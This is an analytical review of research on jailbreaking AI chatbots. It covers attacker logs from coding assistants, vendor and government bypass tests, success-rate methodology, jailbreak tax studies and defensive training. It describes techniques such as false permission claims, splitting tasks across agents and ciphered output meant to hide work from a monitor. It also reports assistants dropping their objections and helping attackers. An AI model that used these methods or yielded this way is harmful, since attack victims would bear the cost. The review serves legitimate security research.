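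Users can disguise the wording of a request so that the model's refusal training or a filter doesn't catch it. Encodings and odd characters are conspicuous, and Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's tests suggest they now work poorly against large products. Replacing alarming words with neutral ones is much harder to notice. The question then sounds ordinary, so a defender has to judge what the answer could be used for.

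A program can also search for a jailbreak by testing many variations. It can find quirks of a model that no person would think of, and the resulting text may look like nonsense, which is a sign of an attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) cites an automated attacker with success rates above 90% within five turns (a turn is one message and its reply). A search against a commercial product also produces a burst of similar messages, unless the attacker runs the search privately on an open model and sends the product only the result.

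### Logs from real attackers

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a history of prompts on the user's computer. Some attackers accidentally exposed theirs online, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected them. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) is the closest look so far at how criminals deal with refusals. Cisco sells security products, including some for AI.

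Users mostly got past refusals by claiming to have permission, and the researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Some users said they owned the equipment, and others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. One fraudster stored a general claim of permission in the assistant's memory, so that it applied to every later session.

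The weakness of such checks is clearest in a bulk-mail operation that Cisco Talos describes. The operator wanted to send real messages to a huge collection of old addresses to find out which still worked. The assistant at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had no connection to the service mentioned in the messages. When the operator claimed the recipients were former users, the assistant dropped its objection and supplied an innocent explanation for the dataset names, although the operator had elsewhere described the datasets as separate groups of other companies' customers.

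Users have also got past refusals by splitting up tasks. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided computer break-ins among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which was given the full objective, and its makers reportedly favoured neutral wording in the instructions. Researchers found little or no evidence of refusals, and the operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

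Models did refuse in some of the logs. When apparent novices asked for help attacking companies' systems for bounties, the models frequently asked for proof of authorisation, although repeating the words "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to get past this. Another user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model resisted more and more as the purpose became obvious, but it had already written the basic tool. A third attacker argued at length with a model that would not help, then switched to an uncensored model that did, and the attack went ahead.

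Cisco Talos does not count how often each method appeared or how often it failed, so "most of the time" is the researchers' impression. Careless attackers are probably over-represented, since careful ones don't leave their logs open. The logs are also from coding tools, whose users often have good reasons to ask about attacks. Nick Biasini of Talos says in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for flaws for a living.

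### Tests on products and models

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 popular chat products for *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. The researchers used each product as it was in November 2024, with its default model, typing in the prompts and checking the replies by hand. They tried six single-message methods and two multi-message methods, with five prompts per method and five attempts per prompt. They had expected the products to have robust protections beyond their models' training, but every product was vulnerable to some extent.

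On five kinds of harmful content, including malware and hate speech, single-message methods succeeded 21% to 28% of the time and multi-message methods 40% to 55%. This comparison is unfair to the single-message methods. Unit 42 chose the two multi-message methods because they were the most effective it had observed, and it acknowledges that this may have biased the result. The single-message average also includes several methods that hardly worked. Storytelling, a single-message method, succeeded on 74% of malware attempts, compared with 57% for the better multi-message method.

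The success rate of DAN prompts had fallen to between 7.5% and 9.2%, probably because developers had trained models against them. Other role-play prompts, which exploit much the same weakness, still worked between 49% and 70% of the time, so providers had largely dealt with the famous wording without fixing the weakness behind it. They had protected memorised text better, as attempts to extract training data or personal information almost always failed.

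In May 2026, Conley and Chang of Cisco reported a fairer comparison of short and long attacks. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The longer attacks used role play, ambiguous context, gradual escalation, splitting up information and reframing refused requests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The table shows attack success rates for some of the models.

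| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Longer attacks succeeded more often on most of the models, but less often on all three of Amazon's Nova models. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. On average, gradual escalation succeeded 20% of the time and role play 30%, but within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

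Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that products add, and Cisco had picked many of the prompts because they were known to work well, so these percentages are not the odds that someone using a chat product would face. The next section covers how to read success rates like these.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described how Cisco researchers had steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information about biological weapons within five turns. It also gave a range of 8% to 88% for 15 models, but those figures almost certainly come from the general test in May and are not success rates for biological weapons. The range, the number of models and the five companies all match that test, which covered everything from profanity to murder and in which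 Grok reached 88%. The Next Web gives no separate rate for the biological weapons questions and doesn't say how useful the answers were.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and sells no security products, ran a covert test for its report *Artificial Intelligence*. Investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks on crowds or on the electrical grid. All four products blocked some of their efforts, such as by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators got around this with common techniques and had a plan from each product in under 12 hours. They confirmed through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the plans were feasible. None of the information was new, but GAO estimated that the products had reduced weeks or months of work to hours. GAO ran the test as a demonstration,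 with one type of attack per product, so the results don't show how often such attempts succeed.

Meincke and colleagues' experiment, run at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, is the most carefully controlled of these studies. The experiment used pairs of prompts asking for help making one of six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. The two prompts in each pair were similar in length and tone, but only one used a principle of persuasion from social psychology. The researchers tested seven principles on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, running each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model graded the replies as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

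Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. It is a two-step form of gradual escalation in which the model first agrees to a milder, related request. Liking, which includes praise, raised compliance only from 19% to 26%. In an earlier study, which used an older, smaller model and an easier request, persuasion added about 40 percentage points, so the newer models seem more resistant.

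Compliance also varied without persuasion, from 19% to 57% depending on the setting of the question. That spread is much wider than the 16 points that persuasion added on average, so much of what looks like skill at persuading a model may be luck with the surrounding context. Meincke and colleagues also deliberately chose substances that models neither always refused nor always helped with. That is sensible for measuring an effect, but the result may not carry over to requests that models refuse almost every time.

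### Why one technique works across vendors

Two techniques that became public in April 2025 worked on most of the leading chatbots. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software flaws with US government sponsorship, described both in warning VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The warning lists eight products affected by a technique based on fiction: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The other technique exploited the models' ability to describe their own refusals and affected all of these except Meta AI. For each technique, almost identical wording worked on all the affected products.

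The list is not entirely reliable. Elsewhere in the same note, the CERT Coordination Center marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the fiction technique. DeepSeek's reply may explain this. The company didn't deny that the technique worked, but argued that it was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in DeepSeek's architecture.

A flaw in ordinary software seldom affects eight rival products unless they share code. The note calls the weakness systemic but doesn't explain it. The products probably share it partly because their models learn from similar kinds of text and then go through similar safety training, with the gaps described in the previous section. Meincke and colleagues make a similar argument about persuasion, which worked on models from three companies with different approaches to safety. The companies also want many of the same customers, including novelists and security professionals,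 so each allows some requests that are framed as fiction or claim permission. Attackers can use the same framing and claims on any of the products.

Models with similar weaknesses can have very different bypass success rates. According to GovConExec, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts in tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while American models responded to 8%. Conley and Chang also found gaps of 80 points or more between models under the same strategy. The CERT note records that the techniques worked but not how many attempts they took, so a prompt that "works on eight products" might still fail most of the time on some of them.

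### Skilled specialists and plausible stories

People commonly picture the person behind a bypass as either a specialist who spends days or weeks looking for a weakness or an ordinary user who tells the model a plausible story.

The people in Talos' logs ranged from novices to experts, and hardly any of them seem to have needed special skill to get past refusals on cybersecurity requests. But a false claim of permission is most believable in this field. The storytelling results from Unit 42 and the Wharton experiment suggest that simple methods also work on other subjects, at least where refusals are not very firm.

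Some users may get dangerous instructions without even inventing a story. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal, hundreds of users had made such requests since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. It is unclear whether these users had to get around a refusal first. If they didn't, their conversations are evidence of missing guardrails rather than bypasses.

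Hacking skill does make a large difference after the bypass, though it has little to do with skill at persuading a model. Talos found that novices produced malicious tools that technically worked but could barely improve them, while experts built sophisticated platforms for breaking into systems. A French-speaking attacker whom Talos rated a novice-to-intermediate programmer fell in between. With AI help and publicly known attack code, this person built a system with a list of 9,180 targets and collected data from 54 of them.

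The case that bypasses are the work of specialists is strongest for finding techniques that other people can reuse. Shen and colleagues' 28 persistent accounts fit this explanation, as do the two techniques in the CERT note, each of which came from a single named reporter. Once a technique is public, anyone can copy it. Techniques may also be sold. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) quotes a forum user who claimed that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. This is one anonymous claim relayed by another security vendor, and it doesn't show that the prompts worked.

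Specialists probably matter more where a provider blocks a whole subject for everyone, because a better excuse won't get past a classifier that ignores excuses. These studies offer little evidence on this, since Conley and Chang excluded such filters and Unit 42's data are from 2024. GAO's investigators got through with common techniques despite suspended accounts and removed text, but they were professionals with hours to spend on each product.

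## How bypasses are measured

Most published figures on jailbreaks are attack success rates, meaning the share of forbidden test requests that a jailbreak gets answered. If researchers apply a jailbreak to 200 forbidden requests and a grader judges 50 of the replies to be harmful answers, the rate is 25%. The rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, how strict the grader was, how many times they tried each request, and whether they tested the bare model or the whole product. Studies differ on all four, so two published rates are seldom directly comparable.

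### The requests and the system under test

Chatbots sometimes answer forbidden requests without a jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stress-tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions malicious requests that systems answered directly, although their safeguards covered other requests in the same category. A jailbreak's success rate should therefore be compared with a baseline, the success rate of the same requests asked plainly. In the Wharton experiment, for example, about two-thirds of the compliance would probably have happened without any persuasion.

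Test sets also vary in difficulty. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on a set built from conversations that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of the test cases for that category. OpenAI also had the same model write a new last reply to each of a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that 0.07% of replies in ordinary use would contain such content, a rate about 70 times lower. OpenAI did not add jailbreaks to either set of conversations, so neither figure is an attack success rate, but attack success rates are just as sensitive to the choice of requests.

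Developers tend to get better results on test requests they write themselves than on public ones. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) simulated a layered filter for government chatbots. The filter detected 70.0% of attacks in scenarios Patil wrote, but only 47.0% of those in JailbreakBench, a public set of requests. The drop was smaller on HarmBench, another public set, from 76.7% to 71.2%.

Many public test sets consist of single messages, and Conley and Chang found that results on these poorly predict how a model behaves in longer conversations. They also cite reviews that found scores on many safety benchmarks tracked a model's general capability more closely than its safety.

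Whether a test covers the bare model or the whole product can matter more than any of this. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. An attacker using the jailbreak could complete 83.0% of the tasks with the product's blocking switched off, 10.0% with it on, and none after OpenAI added further protections. All three are correct success rates for the same jailbreak and model, but the zero applies only to that jailbreak, which OpenAI had already studied and fixed.

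Separate tests of a product's parts don't give its overall bypass rate. Suppose a jailbreak gets past refusal training on 50% of requests and past a classifier on 10%. If the two failures are independent, 5% of requests get through. But the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on whether the classifier misses the same requests that the model answers. Results for Anthropic's Fable models also don't carry over to their Mythos versions, whose safeguards still differ in version 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

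### What counts as an answer

The simplest grader looks for signs of refusal, such as the phrase "I can't help with that", and counts every other reply as a successful bypass. This overcounts, because a jailbroken model may ramble, give advice too vague to use, or confidently describe a procedure that would not work, none of which would help an attacker much. Having people label the replies, as Wei and colleagues did, solves the problem only if the labels also separate good answers from poor ones.

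StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly and colleagues published in 2024, grades usefulness as well. A language model reads the forbidden request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) ÷ 8,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. A vague reply with ratings of 2 and 2 scores 0.25, whereas a grader that only looks for refusals would count it as a complete success. Souly and colleagues found that many published jailbreaks produced replies that complied in form but were worse than the answer to an ordinary harmless question, according to Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

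HarmBench, also from 2024, takes a similar approach with a classifier trained to recognise replies that are actually harmful. Neither method fully solves the problem, because a reply can be specific and convincing but wrong. For example, a grader that doesn't know chemistry will give a high score to a fluent but made-up answer about it. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that many jailbroken outputs were hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and posed no real threat.

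Researchers can reduce random grading errors by using several graders. For *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), researchers made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, then had three language models vote on every apparent success. Voting helps when the graders make different mistakes, but not when all three accept the same plausible nonsense as a success. Rechecking only the apparent successes also leaves uncorrected any harmful reply that the first grader missed.

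### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, has been trying to standardise these choices. In the method from its *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*, testers first grade a system's replies to a fixed set of hazardous prompts as a baseline. They then apply publicly known jailbreaks to those prompts and grade the replies again. The difference between the two results is called the "Resilience Gap". A system with poor baseline safety can have a small gap, so the gap is only meaningful alongside the baseline.

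All 39 models that MLCommons tested this way did worse under attack than without it. Its results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, does not identify the models, so customers can't use it to choose between them.

Version 0.7, from February 2026, has no model scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that they withheld the results because they had not measured how reliable the graders were for each kind of attack. A grader may be accurate on average but fail on replies in an unusual format, which some jailbreaks produce. An apparent weakness in a model could therefore be a weakness in the grader, or the reverse. Most jailbreak studies have the same problem but still publish their rates.

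Version 0.7 classifies attacks by how they alter the prompt. The four main families are small changes of wording that keep the meaning, encodings and formatting, open attempts to override the rules or reframe the request, and combinations or reorderings of instructions. Each test prompt must fit exactly one category at the lowest level, so that different organisations label it the same way.

The mix of attacks in a test set can change a model's score even when the model has not changed. Suppose role play succeeds against a model 5% of the time and encoded requests succeed 40% of the time. A test set with four role-play prompts for every encoded one gives a success rate of 12%. Reversing the proportions gives 33%. Maple and colleagues warn that informal collections contain too many famous styles, such as role play, so a developer who trains against those styles can look better than it should.

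The classification covers only single messages and leaves out other languages, instructions hidden in outside material, and attacks that rely mainly on social engineering. These exclusions make the test easier to repeat, but they remove much of what people do in practice. In the logs that Cisco Talos collected, attackers mostly got past refusals by claiming to have permission, which a benchmark with these limits would barely test.

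### The effect of retries

A single-try rate can make a jailbreak look much weaker than it is for someone willing to repeat it. But the earlier figure of 63% after 100 tries at 1% each assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. If half the requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half have none, the average for one try is still 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has answers to only 43% of the requests:

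0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43.

The table adds a more uneven case. All three columns start from the same average.

| Tries per request | All requests have a 1% chance | Half have 2%, half have none | A tenth have 10%, the rest have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% | 10% |

In general, the share of requests answered after n tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all requests, where p is each request's chance of being answered on a single try. Each further increase in p adds less to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so for a given average p, the share is highest when every request has the same chance. The 63% is therefore a ceiling. A single-try average of 1% doesn't show whether repeated tries would eventually unlock nearly all requests or only a tenth of them. To find out, researchers have to repeat each request and report how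 the share answered grows with the number of tries.

Anyone with a program to automate prompts can realistically repeat them on this scale. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI testers used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts to a system that had refused a dangerous request, and the system eventually answered.

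Retries also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly counts 0.5% of safe replies as harmful, it will find at least one false success in 39% of requests after 100 tries, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. OpenAI reports a similar problem with its internal jailbreak test of GPT-5.6, which measures how well the bare model holds out as the attacker's budget grows. OpenAI says the results become noisier at high budgets because both the model and the grader then have to withstand every attack, and it describes the results as "directional rather than definitive".

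A real attacker also has to grade the replies. A benchmark counts a request as answered if any one of 100 replies is harmful, but an attacker without expertise may not be able to tell the one correct reply from several wrong ones. This is less of an obstacle for malware, which the attacker can test by running it, than for a laboratory procedure.

### Adaptive attacks

Repeating an old jailbreak is a weak test of a new defence, because the developers have usually seen it and designed the defence to stop it. An adaptive attack is a stronger test, because the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. This follows a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

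*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, is the best-known demonstration of the difference. They attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Patil adds that human red-teamers got past all 12. The original figures were not necessarily dishonest, because they measured how the defences handled attacks not designed for them.

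Newer defences can still look stronger in their original evaluations than they are against adaptive attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against a defence whose attack success rate had been reported as zero in some settings.

"Adaptive" is also used in a weaker sense, for a program that revises each attempt based on the model's last reply but has no special information about the defence. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, attacks of this kind accounted for most of the remaining weaknesses in both models, while fixed disguises of the wording hardly worked any more, so a test with only fixed prompts would have missed most of the weaknesses.

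Adaptive tests can overstate how easily attackers can bypass a consumer product's defences. The tester may know the defence in detail, see its internal signals and make unlimited attempts, whereas a ChatGPT user sees only replies and may lose their account. But tests with fixed, familiar prompts understate what an attacker who is willing to experiment can do, so a reported bypass rate near zero from such tests alone is weak evidence that a defence works.

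### Hours and dollars to a universal jailbreak

For well-defended products, testers now often measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Engineers rate a safe in a similar way, by how long it would resist a skilled burglar.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Its clearest evidence of progress comes from biological misuse tests on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later one took an expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

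The improvement applies mainly to subjects where companies have concentrated their efforts. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies gave an example in which a bypass took about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, 2025). AISI also compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation), which means more capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences.

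In spring 2026, AISI took about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

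GPT-5.6 followed in July with what OpenAI called its most robust safeguards yet. The company had spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one A100 chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming organisations had also tested the system for over a month. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite GPT-5.6 Sol's help with cyberattacks as the latest evidence that even the most advanced models have universal jailbreaks.

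These hours don't estimate how long a criminal would need. OpenAI let AISI read its safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifier's verdicts as they came in. An outsider would have to infer all of this from blocked messages. AISI's team also had years of practice. But if someone else publishes the bypass, a criminal can use it without doing any of this work.

Anthropic's launch tests of Fable 5 in June had a much better outcome. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. Another 2,000 submissions to a private bounty produced none. A security firm also spent 20 hours trying to get ransomware from an older model, Opus 4.8, protected by Fable's safeguards,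 and failed.

The thousand hours without a universal jailbreak in the public bounty are not comparable to OpenAI's six hours. The bounty's 100,000 attempts average one every 36 seconds, so many must have been quick or automated. Those hours were also spread over many people, most of them starting from nothing, unlike a few hours of work by one experienced team with inside information. An attack success rate of two in 100,000, or 0.002%, would be almost meaningless, because an attacker who finds something that works stops making the attempts that fail.

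The non-profit FAR.AI ran a fairer comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testing four models with the same automated attacks. It broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them by computer and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and calculated what an attacker would have to spend to find one.

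| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

This is also the best evidence here on a Google model, and it puts Gemini 3.1 Pro much closer to Grok than to the two leaders. The gap between $58 and $14,000 is so large that it probably reflects a real difference in protection. But the $14,000 is the estimated price of one search method, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours using expertise and inside information. FAR.AI says that expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models, and that passing does not certify a model as secure. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, discloses that FAR.AI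 tests models for many developers before release, so it is not entirely independent of the companies it ranks.

*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's next-generation model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a fivefold improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the gain extends to longer tasks. These figures measure refusals on a test set OpenAI chose, so they can't be converted into hours of expert work.

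### The jailbreak tax

A successful jailbreak can still make the model's answer worse. A model that has to decode a disguised question, stay in character and reply in an odd format may have less capacity left to solve the problem. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. They usually measure it by applying jailbreaks to harmless questions with known answers, so they don't have to judge whether a weapon recipe would work.

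Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published the most detailed measurements in May 2026. They collected 28 jailbreaks from bug-bounty submissions, the UK and US government institutes and academic papers. Nineteen used ciphers and nine used other methods, such as role play. The researchers applied each one to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them about biology, and tested five Claude models. They also ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, a second time with its reasoning effort at maximum. Since a determined attacker would adjust the wording to get the best results, they tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak. The tax is

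1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

Across the jailbreaks and question sets, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentages of correct answers used to calculate these losses.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, plain | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, jailbroken |
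|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of Opus's remaining performance loss from jailbreaking comes from the cloning questions. On the other four sets, it lost an average of about three percentage points. An attacker may care more about how the models compare than about the percentage lost. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Someone who wants dangerous help is therefore better off jailbreaking a strong model than using a somewhat weaker one that has no guardrails.

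The improvement seems to come mainly from stronger models' ability to decode ciphers that weaker models can't. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues checked, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). Accuracy fell more with longer jailbreaks and on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on the biology questions from WMDP, which mostly test recall. With only five question sets, the link to reasoning is suggestive at best.

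Earlier estimates of the jailbreak tax were much larger. Nikolić and colleagues, who formalised the concept in 2025, tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. According to a summary by Zhu and colleagues, the tax ranged from almost nothing to over 90%. It was highest for attacks in which another language model rewrites the request.

The two studies' figures, 90% and 7.7%, are not directly comparable because the newer study excludes the kind of attack with the highest jailbreak tax. Those attacks rewrite the request, which can change the question, and even a perfect model would then answer the wrong one. All 28 jailbreaks in the newer study leave the question intact or encode it reversibly. The comparison within Zhu and colleagues' study is better evidence of the effect of capability, because the same jailbreaks reduced stronger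 models' performance less.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against current production classifiers, so they don't help an attacker there even if their tax is low. But one automated attack in the study evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced performance by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a company arguing that its model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks making the model less capable.

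Multiple-choice tests understate how much a bypass degrades a model's answers. A model can get about 25% on four-option questions by guessing. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a loss of 39% by Zhu and colleagues' formula. Measured from the 25% guessing baseline, the loss is 64%. In some of the test formats, the model also saw the answer options in plain text after reasoning about the disguised question, which could help it recover from a decoding error. When an attacker asks for a complete procedure, the model has no options to choose from. All the test questions were also harmless, so the researchers had to assume that the results carry over to harmful ones.

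Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on agents, which use tools to work through tasks in many steps. They gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks under nine of the jailbreaks. The average loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice questions. Losses for individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. When a jailbreak used a cipher, the researchers told the agent to write in it throughout the task so that a monitor couldn't read its work, but the agent did so in only about a quarter to three-quarters of its messages. The 40% loss therefore reflects how the researchers adapted the jailbreaks to agents, and a better adaptation might reduce it.

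OpenAI's result on CyberGym suggests that a jailbreak can leave a model's abilities nearly intact, even on agentic tasks that involve hundreds of tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under a universal jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a drop of less than 1%. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also appeared to leave its hacking abilities intact.

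## Training models to resist bypass attempts

The most direct way to make a model resist jailbreaks is to train it on jailbreaks that people have already found, which researchers call adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the model f that makes the smallest average error on examples x with correct answers y. Adversarial training lets an opponent alter each example in the most damaging way first:

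minimise over f: average over (x, y) of [ max over t in T of error( f(t(x)), y ) ].

Adversarial training teaches a chatbot to keep giving the correct answer when an attacker changes the wording of a request. For example, it should refuse a request for ransomware whether the request is made directly or inside a role-play story. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that this method requires developers to know which changes an attacker could make, and they compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole. Developers can judge whether a particular rewording still asks for ransomware, but they can't list every rewording in advance.

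The training data can be simple. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and paired each with a jailbroken version. The model already refused the plain requests, so it was trained to give the same refusal to the jailbroken versions. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) used two harmless requests for every harmful one, because a model trained only on harmful requests could score perfectly by refusing everything. It also used 20 differently worded refusals to keep the model from overfitting to one phrase.

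The gains tend to be narrow. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a Llama 3 model against one form of a jailbreak left its resistance to other forms largely unchanged. Unit 42's results suggest the same about commercial products, which had become resistant to DAN prompts but not to other role play. Tests can miss this problem when they resemble the training data. The consistency study tested 100 new requests in the same format as the training set, so a good score shows that the training works on new subjects but is little evidence that it works on new kinds of jailbreak.

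### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are an attempt to train models to resist bypasses without depending on known attacks. Whatever prompt an attacker uses, a model has to represent something about malware internally to write malware, so this training acts on the model's activations. It pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original patterns while keeping those for harmless text the same. If this works, a jailbroken model that begins a harmful reply becomes incoherent and produces nothing useful.

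Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler later broke both publicly released circuit-breaker models with a 100% success rate, after making only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. That attack feeds optimised numbers directly into the model, which a ChatGPT user can't do. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models can still produce harmful content after the training than that a typed jailbreak would make them do so.

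### The instruction hierarchy

A chat model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any web pages it has opened as one long text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares this to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. It proposes ranking the sources of instructions and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. OpenAI's current version, called the chain of command, puts the company's own rules first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's.

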